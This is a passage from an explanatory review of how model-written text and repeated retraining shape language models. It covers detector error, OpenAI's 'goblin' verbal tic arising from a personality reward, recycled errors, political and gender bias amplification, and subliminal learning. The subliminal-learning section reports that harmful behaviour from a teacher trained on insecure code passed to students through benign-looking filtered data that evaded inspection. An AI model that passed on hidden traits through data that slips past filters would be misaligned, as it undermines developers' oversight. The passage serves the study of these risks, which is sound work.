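| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable pages, August 2026 | 24% |

The first and last rows give figures for nearly the same thing a month apart, but one is more than twice the other, so the choice of pages, detector and threshold can affect the figure more than a year's growth in model-written text. None of these figures measures the share of such text in a training set, because developers filter what they crawl.

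Detectors also make mistakes. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Pangram made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but each length band contained only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones. A detector that missed 5% of AI texts would catch all 20 more than a third of the time. The open version that Pew Research Center used flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably in error. If it also flags 1% of today's human pages, the true share for July 2026 is closer to 9% than 10%, assuming it misses no AI text.

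Classifications of single pages are much less reliable than these totals. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open detector on 96% of them. Both detectors classify most pages as human-written, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. This implies that of the pages flagged by at least one detector, only about half were flagged by both.

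Random errors of this kind make the difference between AI pages and human ones look smaller than it is. Systematic errors can make it look larger. For example, a detector that tended to label cheerful marketing prose as AI-written would make AI writing look more cheerful than it is.

### What has changed in the text

Dolezal and colleagues compared the meanings of pages by converting each page into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of pairs. This measure is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Pages involving AI had an average similarity of 0.0701, against 0.0526 for the others. The AI average is 33% higher, but both are very small, as one would expect of pages on unrelated subjects. The difference in tone was larger, with AI pages scoring 0.70 for positive sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1 and the others 0.34.

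Some of that gap may come from the pages' purpose. In 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in about 9% of pages on .com addresses but only about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses. Commercial pages tend to be upbeat whoever writes them, so a fair test would compare AI and human pages of the same kind.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web as a whole changed with the share of AI text. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because AI's share rose throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that rose.

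They found no significant link with factual errors, which human fact-checkers counted, or with sameness of style, though 83% of American adults in their survey leaned towards believing that individual styles are disappearing. The correlation for style was 0.24, and with about 33 months of data it would have to exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant. But the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.54, so style may be converging as strongly as meaning. The style test was also crude, because it compared the sets of three-character sequences at the start of each page and so would barely detect a shared habit such as ending on a hopeful note.

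Counting particular habits is more sensitive. Bestvater and colleagues did this for pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

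The frequency of words typical of AI text doubled within a year and then stayed level for two years, even though AI's share of .com pages more than doubled in that time. Em dash use hardly changed until 2025 and then nearly doubled. It is more likely that successive models had different habits than that all models were approaching one fixed style, because the marks of a fixed style should have kept spreading as AI text did. People may also have learned to delete words like "delve". The figures for early 2023 come from few pages, because little of the web had been published since ChatGPT's release.

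News articles have changed less. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared roughly 30,000 articles from 2018 with as many from 2024. Words typical of AI rose from 23 to 35 per 10,000, but vocabulary did not become less varied. One measure slides a 50-word window along an article and calculates the proportion of different words in it. The average was 0.88 in both years, or 44 words out of 50. A second measure was also flat, and a third rose by 19%, which means articles took longer to become repetitive.

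All three measures describe variety within a single article. If every journalist used the same 44 words, every article would still score 0.88. Fitterer and colleagues suspect that such measures are unsuitable for detecting a loss of variety across a large collection. Their result does rule out a simple decline in which each article uses fewer different words.

### The same metaphor everywhere, without retraining

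Web text could become more uniform without any change in the models, because many people who use the same model will publish similar text. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models also give very similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with long identical passages. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one in which time is a river and one in which it is a weaver.

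*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 15 newer models and 50 answers from each. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, while weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, instead of two clusters. Time was also a favourable example, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the 11 other topics tested.

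Suppose that people writing unaided choose the river 20% of the time (an invented figure, because neither team collected human answers) and that models choose it 80% of the time. If models write 35% of new pages, rivers appear in 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 20% = 41% of new metaphors. Their share has roughly doubled, although no model has learned from another's output. Tone can shift in the same way. With the sentiment scores that Dolezal and colleagues measured, a web that is 35% AI text would average 0.47 instead of 0.34, even if every person and every model kept writing as before.

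This effect stops growing once the share of AI text stops growing, which Graphite reports has happened for articles. It is also not evidence of how the next model will write. A successor that exactly matched the new mixture would use the river in 41% of its metaphors, half as often as its predecessors, so the web could become more uniform while models became less so. Researchers have to put the same requests to successive models to find out whether they are converging, and need to know what each model was trained on to explain why.

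The similarity between models is easy to overstate. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as convergent if their similarity exceeded 0.8, and used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs still did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. It could come from shared training data, distillation, similar rewards, or the river metaphor being old and popular among people.

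### How the goblins spread

The best-documented verbal habit of a commercial model is the frequent mention of goblins by OpenAI's models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, and staff checked it for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, largely in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, which mentioned such creatures even more.

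OpenAI then found that most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, whose instructions described a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The published part of the instructions doesn't mention creatures, so OpenAI looked at how it had trained the personality. During reinforcement learning, it had rewarded answers for how well they fitted the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that answers with either word got a higher reward in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

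This step is selection, as in the replicator equation, because answers containing the word "goblin" influenced the model more than answers without it. OpenAI published how often such answers received a higher reward, but not how much higher. The model must already have used the word sometimes for the reward to reinforce it, probably because it was asked for playful language.

OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. For instance, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5%, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05%. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training on one kind can change the other. This is *generalisation* within a model, and it can happen without training a later model. Someone with records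 of only the ordinary answers would see the word spread with no reward favouring it, and could easily mistake this for attraction.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately reproduced such spreading. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always mentioned goblins, each time with one fixed instruction at the start. When the instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that instruction and in 39.4% under others. When the instruction described a "Playful Mentor", the habit spread much less, and the rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that instruction than under others. Across 15 instructions and four habits, the habits generally spread more when the instruction kept the model's internal state closer to its default.

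On that evidence, a habit trained into a personality as distinctive as Nerdy should leak rather little, which fits the concentration OpenAI saw. But Zhao and colleagues also found that order matters. When they taught the goblin habit first with no special instruction and then again under a distinctive one, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Creature words in ordinary training data could therefore have helped the effect of later Nerdy rewards to spread. This is speculative, since OpenAI's models are far larger than Zhao and colleagues' and learned the habit from rewards rather than examples.

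*Inheritance* would be a third process, in which a later model learns the habit from text that an earlier model wrote. OpenAI reuses answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and never offered it in GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

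That is probably inheritance in part, but GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on the new model directly. Separating the two effects would require training GPT-5.5 twice with the same rewards, once with the creature examples and once without. OpenAI describes no such comparison. It later removed the reward and also filtered the creature words out of the training data, so a decline in later models would not show which change mattered more.

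The search also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The variant that spread therefore seems to be a disposition to mention odd creatures, and "goblin" was its most noticeable sign. A filter that deletes a list of words may leave that disposition in place.

No part of this route requires the open web. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text online to affect pretraining but probably not the later stages of training, for which developers mostly generate new data. The goblins spread through those later stages within months.

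### What outsiders could see

LM Arena, a site where users compare models, confirmed the trend with a chart of creature words in its own traffic. The trend was much harder to explain from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published just before OpenAI's account, tested five GPT models with simple requests, ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins.

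The author took this as evidence against a cause in the training rewards and thought a state that coding sometimes brings out was more likely. OpenAI's account showed that the rewards were responsible. Ten attempts are too few to catch a rare habit, and a one-word answer leaves no room for the playful metaphors in which the goblins appeared. One commenter on the post, whose standing instructions asked for wry humour, had been getting goblins in every other reply.

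OpenAI could determine more because it had the rewards, the rejected answers and the training data. But its account is a retrospective reconstruction of its own model's behaviour, and it includes no run that removed only the reward. The evidence supports selection fairly well, generalisation well and inheritance only tentatively.

### An error that nobody's taste explains

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, although scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory method. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in two columns. Digitisation software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

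The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. That was probably a separate accident, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

To test whether language models had learned the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test, the 17 most likely completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. Witzenberger explains in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that comparing old and new models shows roughly when the phrase entered the training data. The team concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

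This is close to the test of absent forms, and the result favours copying over attraction. Attraction would not lead a model to a meaningless phrase over a common one, and the models that had presumably not been trained on the phrase did not produce it. However, GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so it may simply memorise rare passages better. Completing a passage from a 1950s paper also tests whether a model has memorised that paper, not whether it tends to use the phrase in new writing.

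The phrase's survival in later models also doesn't show that they learned it from earlier ones. GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could each have learned it from the same badly scanned pages, without any model's output re-entering a training set. By contrast, goblins turned up in a new model's fine-tuning data, in text that earlier models had written.

People also spread the phrase. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes it as a "fingerprint" of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. One paper containing it matched an advertisement offering places on its author list. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that a model may have picked up the phrase from a scan and that one network of authors then copied the machine's text from paper to paper. But translators could also have made the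 Farsi error repeatedly without a model. If they did, some of the 22 papers did not get the phrase from a common source, and that part of the spread would be transformation.

Selection now works against the phrase in journals. An automated screening tool flags it, Springer Nature retracted one paper, and another publisher changed the wording to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the phrase and later issued a correction. On the web, however, coverage of the error spreads the phrase, because every article about it adds another copy for crawlers to collect. A filter that dropped all pages with the phrase would also drop the pages that explain why it is wrong.

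### Errors that mostly did not spread

Both expressions became famous because they spread, so we can't infer much from them about how often errors or tics spread. A better estimate starts from a list of errors chosen without regard to whether they later spread. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) used errors in European Union laws and internet technical standards that the authorities themselves had corrected.

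A public dataset of EU law made for training models still contained 95.5% of the 2,082 errors that could be checked, because it archives the laws as first published. Copying by others was much rarer. In large public samples of web text, Gracia found copies of at least 124 of 1,764 errors in EU law (7.0%) and at least 60 of 2,321 errors in internet standards (2.6%). These are minimum figures, but they suggest that most errors don't spread the way "vegetative electron microscopy" did.

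Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on an important correction. When a model chose one version, it gave the erroneous one 45% of the time, which is close to chance. On one question, about a safety test for plastics that touch food, all five models wrongly said that the test was not mandatory. They may have learned this from the uncorrected law or guessed that an obscure test is optional. A wrong answer about a legal rule with two plausible versions is much weaker evidence of copying than a repeated phrase that makes no sense.

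When the models saw both versions without labels, they chose the corrected one in 53% of cases. When each version was dated and the correction was labeled, the four larger models chose the correction at least 99% of the time. They could use information about which version applied when it was given, but had not reliably learned it.

Gracia also tested more directly whether models inherit errors from the data, by comparing a model trained on a legal collection that includes the EU dataset with the same model before that training. The legal model rated the erroneous wording as more probable in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, and the original model did so in 54.6%, a difference well within chance. Finding an error in a training set therefore does not show that a model has adopted it. Gracia, who co-founded a company that sells related tools, had predicted the opposite result. A single AI model made nearly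 all the judgments in the study, but this comparison depends only on the probabilities that the two models assigned.

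## Experiments on social bias and political lean over repeated retraining

Several teams have measured how gender stereotypes and political slant change when models train on their own text. These biases do much more harm than goblins and nonsense phrases. Most of the experiments have no filter, so selection predicts only chance changes, while attraction predicts that series of models will converge even if their first training texts leaned in opposite directions.

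### Twenty generations of senators' tweets

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran the longest of these experiments. In each generation, they randomly picked one of four small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM-1.7B or Falcon3-1B), fine-tuned it and had it write new posts. They added these and fresh human posts to a growing pool, then fine-tuned the next base model on 4,000 posts drawn at random from the pool. They ran each condition five times.

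The effect of the share of model-written posts among the additions varied by dataset. On ordinary tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when the share was a sixteenth, but the losses grew as the share rose to a half and then levelled off. On Wikipedia paragraphs, diversity fell most at intermediate shares. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn most readily from text that already fits their prior, so they learn little from the human half of a mixed training set and are effectively trained on less text. In a toy simulation, learners with a preference for even numbers produced the same pattern, but only if the human data contained no even numbers.

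The political experiment used tweets that US senators posted in 2021. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. The team built five starting sets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing.

Strong leans in either direction became milder over the generations. A moderate left lean grew, however, and a moderate right lean turned into a left one. These sound like three different effects, but a single attractor slightly left of centre would produce them all. Suppose it lies at 45 and retraining closes half the distance to it:

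| Lean of the human tweets | Lean after retraining | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32.5 | Left lean shrinks |
| 48 | 46.5 | Left lean grows |
| 52 | 48.5 | Right lean becomes a left lean |
| 80 | 62.5 | Right lean shrinks |

Consistent with this, neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer, while the share of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same. Few tweets stopped being political. When Kovač and colleagues excluded neutral tweets from the calculation, the lean that retraining left unchanged was further left, so they propose two tendencies, one towards neutrality and one towards the left.

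Selection cannot explain the change because there was no filter, and chance would not have pushed opposite extremes towards the middle. The fresh human tweets can't explain it either, because they came from each series' own starting mixture and so slowed the change. If attraction is the cause, the end state should also depend on the model. When the team used the same base model in every generation, Falcon3 ended only slightly further left and Llama only slightly less far left. This is a weak test because four models trained on similar web text may well share an attractor.

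### What else could moderate a tweet

The team checked its AI judge against human ratings for text quality, but not for political lean. A constant error in the lean scores would not make the series appear to converge, because it would shift their first and last scores equally. But it could misplace the centre. If the judge scored every tweet five points too far left, an attractor at true neutrality would appear at 45 instead of 50, and the leans that seemed to grow or reverse would in fact only have become milder.

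Sorting the human tweets by the judge's scores also exaggerates the difference between them and the last generation. Some tweets count as extreme only because the judge overrated them, so a model that learned their real lean perfectly would still seem to write milder ones. But this doesn't explain why the lean kept moving from one generation to the next.

The sampling settings may also have contributed. The models generated text at a high temperature of 1.5, but min-p sampling excluded any token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. This favours stock phrases, and politicians' stock phrases are probably milder than the rest of their language. If so, the attractor depends partly on the settings and would move if the developer changed them.

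### One website at a time

A model's values may not change uniformly across different kinds of text. Kovač and colleagues ran 200 further series on mixtures of Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and tweets, and asked each model to write all three. They then tested whether six properties of the human text from each site, such as its quality and its variety of meaning, predicted the losses on that site and on the other two. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects linked the human text from one site to losses on another.

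Even those three may be due to chance, because the analysis included 72 possible effects between sites, and about 3.6 of them would look significant at the usual 5% threshold if none were real. Within sites, 18 of 36 possible effects were significant.

This result is evidence against the idea that biased text from one part of the web will bias everything a model writes. A model trained on angry tweets may still write ordinary encyclopedia entries. But the experiment measured quality and diversity, not opinions, and the instructions told the model which kind of text to write. In OpenAI's case, references to goblins did spread from one personality to others. The analysis also looked only for influences from the human text, so it would miss a tendency that the model itself introduced across all three sites.

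### Nurses and attorneys

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender stereotypes in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so about half of the text remained human. In few-shot generation, it saw three human examples and wrote a complete biography for a given profession.

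After each round, the model read human biographies that it had not trained on and chose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the team subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. They then squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. This measure gives large differences extra weight, so gaps of 40 and 0 points in two professions combine to about 28 points, although their ordinary average is 20.

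The table shows the gap and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives a score of about 25%. Here, each round continued training the previous round's model.

| Rounds after the first human training | Seeded: gap / MMLU | Few-shot: gap / MMLU | Human text only: gap / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 12.6 / 40.3 |
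| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 11.3 / 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 12.4 / 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 12.6 / 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | – |

The gap widened only when the model trained on its own text. No filter chose the biographies, so this too is transformation, but the change was uneven across occupations. Nurses and attorneys account for two thirds of the increase in the average squared gap under seeded generation. The model's recognition rate was initially 9 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses, and 43 points higher after five rounds. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 points to 49.

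Those two look like familiar stereotypes getting stronger. Filmmakers fit that pattern less well, since a gap of under 3 points in favour of women grew to 29. For physicians, the gap went from 5 points to 44 and then down to 12 in three consecutive rounds. The team reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to chance.

Other bias tests also gave conflicting results. The score on SoFA, which measures how unevenly a model rates stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 under seeded generation. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of sentence pairs in which the model favored the stereotyped version fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

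The few-shot gap's return to 13.5 probably doesn't mean the model became fairer. Its accuracy at naming professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gender gap. The gap for attorneys rose to 44 points and then almost disappeared, while the gap for nurses was still 29 points in the last round.

In another version, Proskurina and colleagues restarted from the same model in each round, so that only the text carried over. The seeded gap rose to 17.5 in the first round and then fluctuated between 14.2 and 18.3. The few-shot gap rose more gradually, reaching 19.7 in the fourth round. So one round of training on model-written text was enough to widen the gap, but the evidence is mixed on whether the bias then builds up through the text alone.

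### Does bias rise before ability falls?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before general ability declines, and could therefore serve as an early warning of collapse. The first-round results support them. Under seeded generation, the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU fell by only 0.2, and in the restarted version the gap grew by 4.3 points while MMLU did not fall.

After that, the order no longer holds. Between the first and third rounds of seeded generation, MMLU fell by more than 6 points while the gap stayed near 16, and the gap jumped again only afterwards.

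MMLU also fell in the human-text series, to 34.6 after four rounds, barely above the 33.8 in the seeded series. Most of the seeded model's loss therefore seems to come from repeatedly training a tiny model on nothing but biographies, whether people or a model wrote them. The wider gender gap comes from the model-written text. If the two have different causes, a rising gap is not a warning sign of a fall in ability, even if it comes first.

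The team also stresses that perplexity improved as bias grew. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that this text became more predictable.

### Two starting points, two destinations

In an earlier experiment, series of models with different starting texts did not converge. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, had it write the same number of articles by continuing pieces of the originals, and trained the next model on only those new articles. They did this for ten rounds.

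When the human articles came equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, a classifier labelled 53.7% of the first model's articles right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6% by the sixth round of retraining and then levelled off. When all the human articles were centrist, the centrist share of the models' articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

GPT-2's deterministic generation may explain this. It always gives the same continuation for the same prompt, presumably the most likely one. Like a very low sampling temperature, this favours whatever is already ahead and can create several attractors. Before any fine-tuning, 47% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and 48% were centrist, so left-leaning articles started far behind.

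Adding a random 10% of the human articles to each round's training data reduced the right-leaning share in the balanced series to 41.9%. It did not stop the rise in the centrist series, where the added articles were all centrist, so human text corrects a slant only if it doesn't have the same slant.

By the tenth round, much of the text was barely coherent. One article consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. Late scores like this one are therefore weak evidence of political opinion.

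### When developers choose the outputs

A proper test of selection requires a filter, but Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) first retrained models on news without one in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds on its own continuations of news articles, most of them from right-leaning outlets. The share of right-leaning continuations on a balanced test set rose from 56% to 71%. Training on human text instead raised it to 60%. MMLU fell only from 58.2 to 56.5. This is better evidence than the biographies that a slant can grow while general ability stays nearly the same, although the text became less fluent in the first round.

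When each round restarted from the base model, the share reached only 65%, compared with 61% with human text. As with the gender gap, more of the build-up seems to come from continuing to train the same model than from the text itself.

Llama moved right on these news articles, whereas a smaller Llama and three other models shifted senators' tweets slightly left. The two teams used different measures and different texts, so either could explain the difference. But the results don't support the idea that language models share a single political attractor on every subject.

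Wang, Cai and colleagues also simulated left-leaning readers abandoning the model by reducing the share of prompts taken from left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% over the three rounds. This selection among prompts should have sped up the move to the right, but it made almost no difference with Llama-2-7B. The right-leaning share reached 74.0% with the shrinking supply and 74.6% with a constant one, so what the model did to the articles mattered more than which articles it received.

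Selecting the outputs had a clearer effect. The team had Qwen2.5-1.5B write four continuations of each article and kept the ones that scored best on fluency and on similarity to the article's real continuation. Similarity served as a rough check that the political lean had survived. Of the five remedies tested, a version of this filter limited the rightward shift most. That version also added extra text from left-leaning prompts, so selection accounts for only part of the effect. A simpler filter that scored political lean directly limited the shift less.

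A filter can change the course of a political lean, as we would expect if model outputs evolve by selection. The team only tried to reduce the slant, so they did not run the harder test of reversing the filter.

In another experiment, the team used preference tuning that favored the more fluent of two answers, whatever its politics. With the shrinking supply of left-leaning prompts, the right-leaning share fell from 63% to 61% over three rounds instead of rising. Perhaps fluent continuations leaned less to the right, which would be selection for a correlated trait. Or the rightward shift may have been a side effect of deteriorating text, and disappeared when the text stopped deteriorating. Preference tuning also changes a model differently from ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

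All of these filters acted on one series of models at a time. Wei and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the effect of people's choices can grow, weaken or reverse when several models train on one another's recycled text. Wang, Cai and colleagues used no filter and took half of the synthetic text from another language model, and the right-leaning share still rose from 62% to 72% in three rounds.

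## How training data and later training pass on a model's traits

A filter that favours a trait changes later models only to the extent that they inherit the change. In the earlier example, a filter kept passages with a certain word 1.5 times as often as others, and the word's share rose from 10% towards 100%, assuming each model reproduced the filtered share exactly. If each new model's share instead moved a tenth of the way from the filtered share back to 10%, it would settle at 74%. If it moved halfway back, it would settle at 16%.

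Some traits pass on through text that mentions them. OpenAI could search for goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, for example, because the word was there. Other traits can pass through text that never mentions them.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, to tell a model to love owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of random numbers, and a program discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction.

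When the model was GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. That student had also trained on lists of numbers, so training on numbers can't by itself explain the difference.

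Code and worked mathematics also carried traits, including harmful ones. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Its student began to give harmful answers too, even though the team had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked benign.

Cloud and colleagues found no hints of the trait that had slipped past the filter, either by asking language models to detect them or by reading many examples themselves. Changing the student model gave stronger evidence against such hints. Qwen2.5 picked up no preference from numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, although any capable model should have been able to learn it if the numbers somehow meant "owl". GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved version. The later article in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits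 through hidden signals in data* (2026), accordingly limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

### Why a shared base model helps

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A made-up model with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, shows why. Its tendency to write certain numbers is a + b, and its tendency to name owls is a. The teacher's a then rises to 1, which raises both tendencies to 1.

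The student trains only to match the number tendency. It can do so by raising either weight, and ordinary training raises both equally, to 0.5 each. The student's tendency to name owls also rises to 0.5, although nothing in its training concerned owls. In an unrelated model, the number tendency might depend on b and a third weight, c, so that model could match the numbers just as well without changing a.

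In general, let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the table of how much each output responds to each weight. The outputs then differ by about JΔ. A step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap of that direction with Δ is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. But this result covers one small step, and only experiments can show how much of a trait the student picks up after thousands of steps.

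### An artefact of the adapter?

Most of the follow-up experiments used a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning cheaper. It leaves each table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the thin tables, and α is a scaling factor. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts only 64,000.

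Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depended heavily on this rank. They trained students based on Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The preference for dolphins never transferred. Transfer was weaker at ranks below and above the best one, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of the adapter.

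*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, at every rank, but low ranks need larger adjustments. With a suitable rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning, using teachers whose internal activity the researchers had altered directly.

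Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of lists, but that memorising gets harder with every new list. A single shift towards the teacher's preference would help it fit all of them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces the effect to one direction in the model's internal activity. As Feng and colleagues' explanation predicts, high-rank students acquired the preference less strongly from 10,000 lists repeated 40 times than from 25,800 different lists seen twice. A penalty on large weights made a rank-256 student acquire the preference about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 student.

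These results are close to best cases, because Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Real training sets also mix text from many sources, so no single teacher's preference could account for the mix.

Nief and colleagues' other criticism, that the inherited preference depends on the training prompt, still stands. They trained a student under Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. Across adapter ranks, the student named wolves up to 50.4% of the time under that prompt, up to 19.9% under a prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT, and up to 13.1% with an empty prompt. When the team switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared. Feng and colleagues tested students under the same default prompt as in training, so their results don't answer this criticism. A preference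 that appears only under the training prompt is a narrow kind of inheritance, although a developer may well use the same default prompt in training and in the finished product.

### How much gets through

Later work has also loosened the requirement for a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models available in several versions that differed in starting weights, data or data order. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparable control student did, and measured the gain in probability in those runs.

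| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

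The result in every row is well beyond chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model. But the effect between unrelated models is usually tiny, and Pythia's strongest transfers between different models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its language.

Part of the signal is very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number had appeared at the start of a list. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A "hidden signal" can thus be little more than a slight excess of certain numbers, and language models learn such frequencies well.

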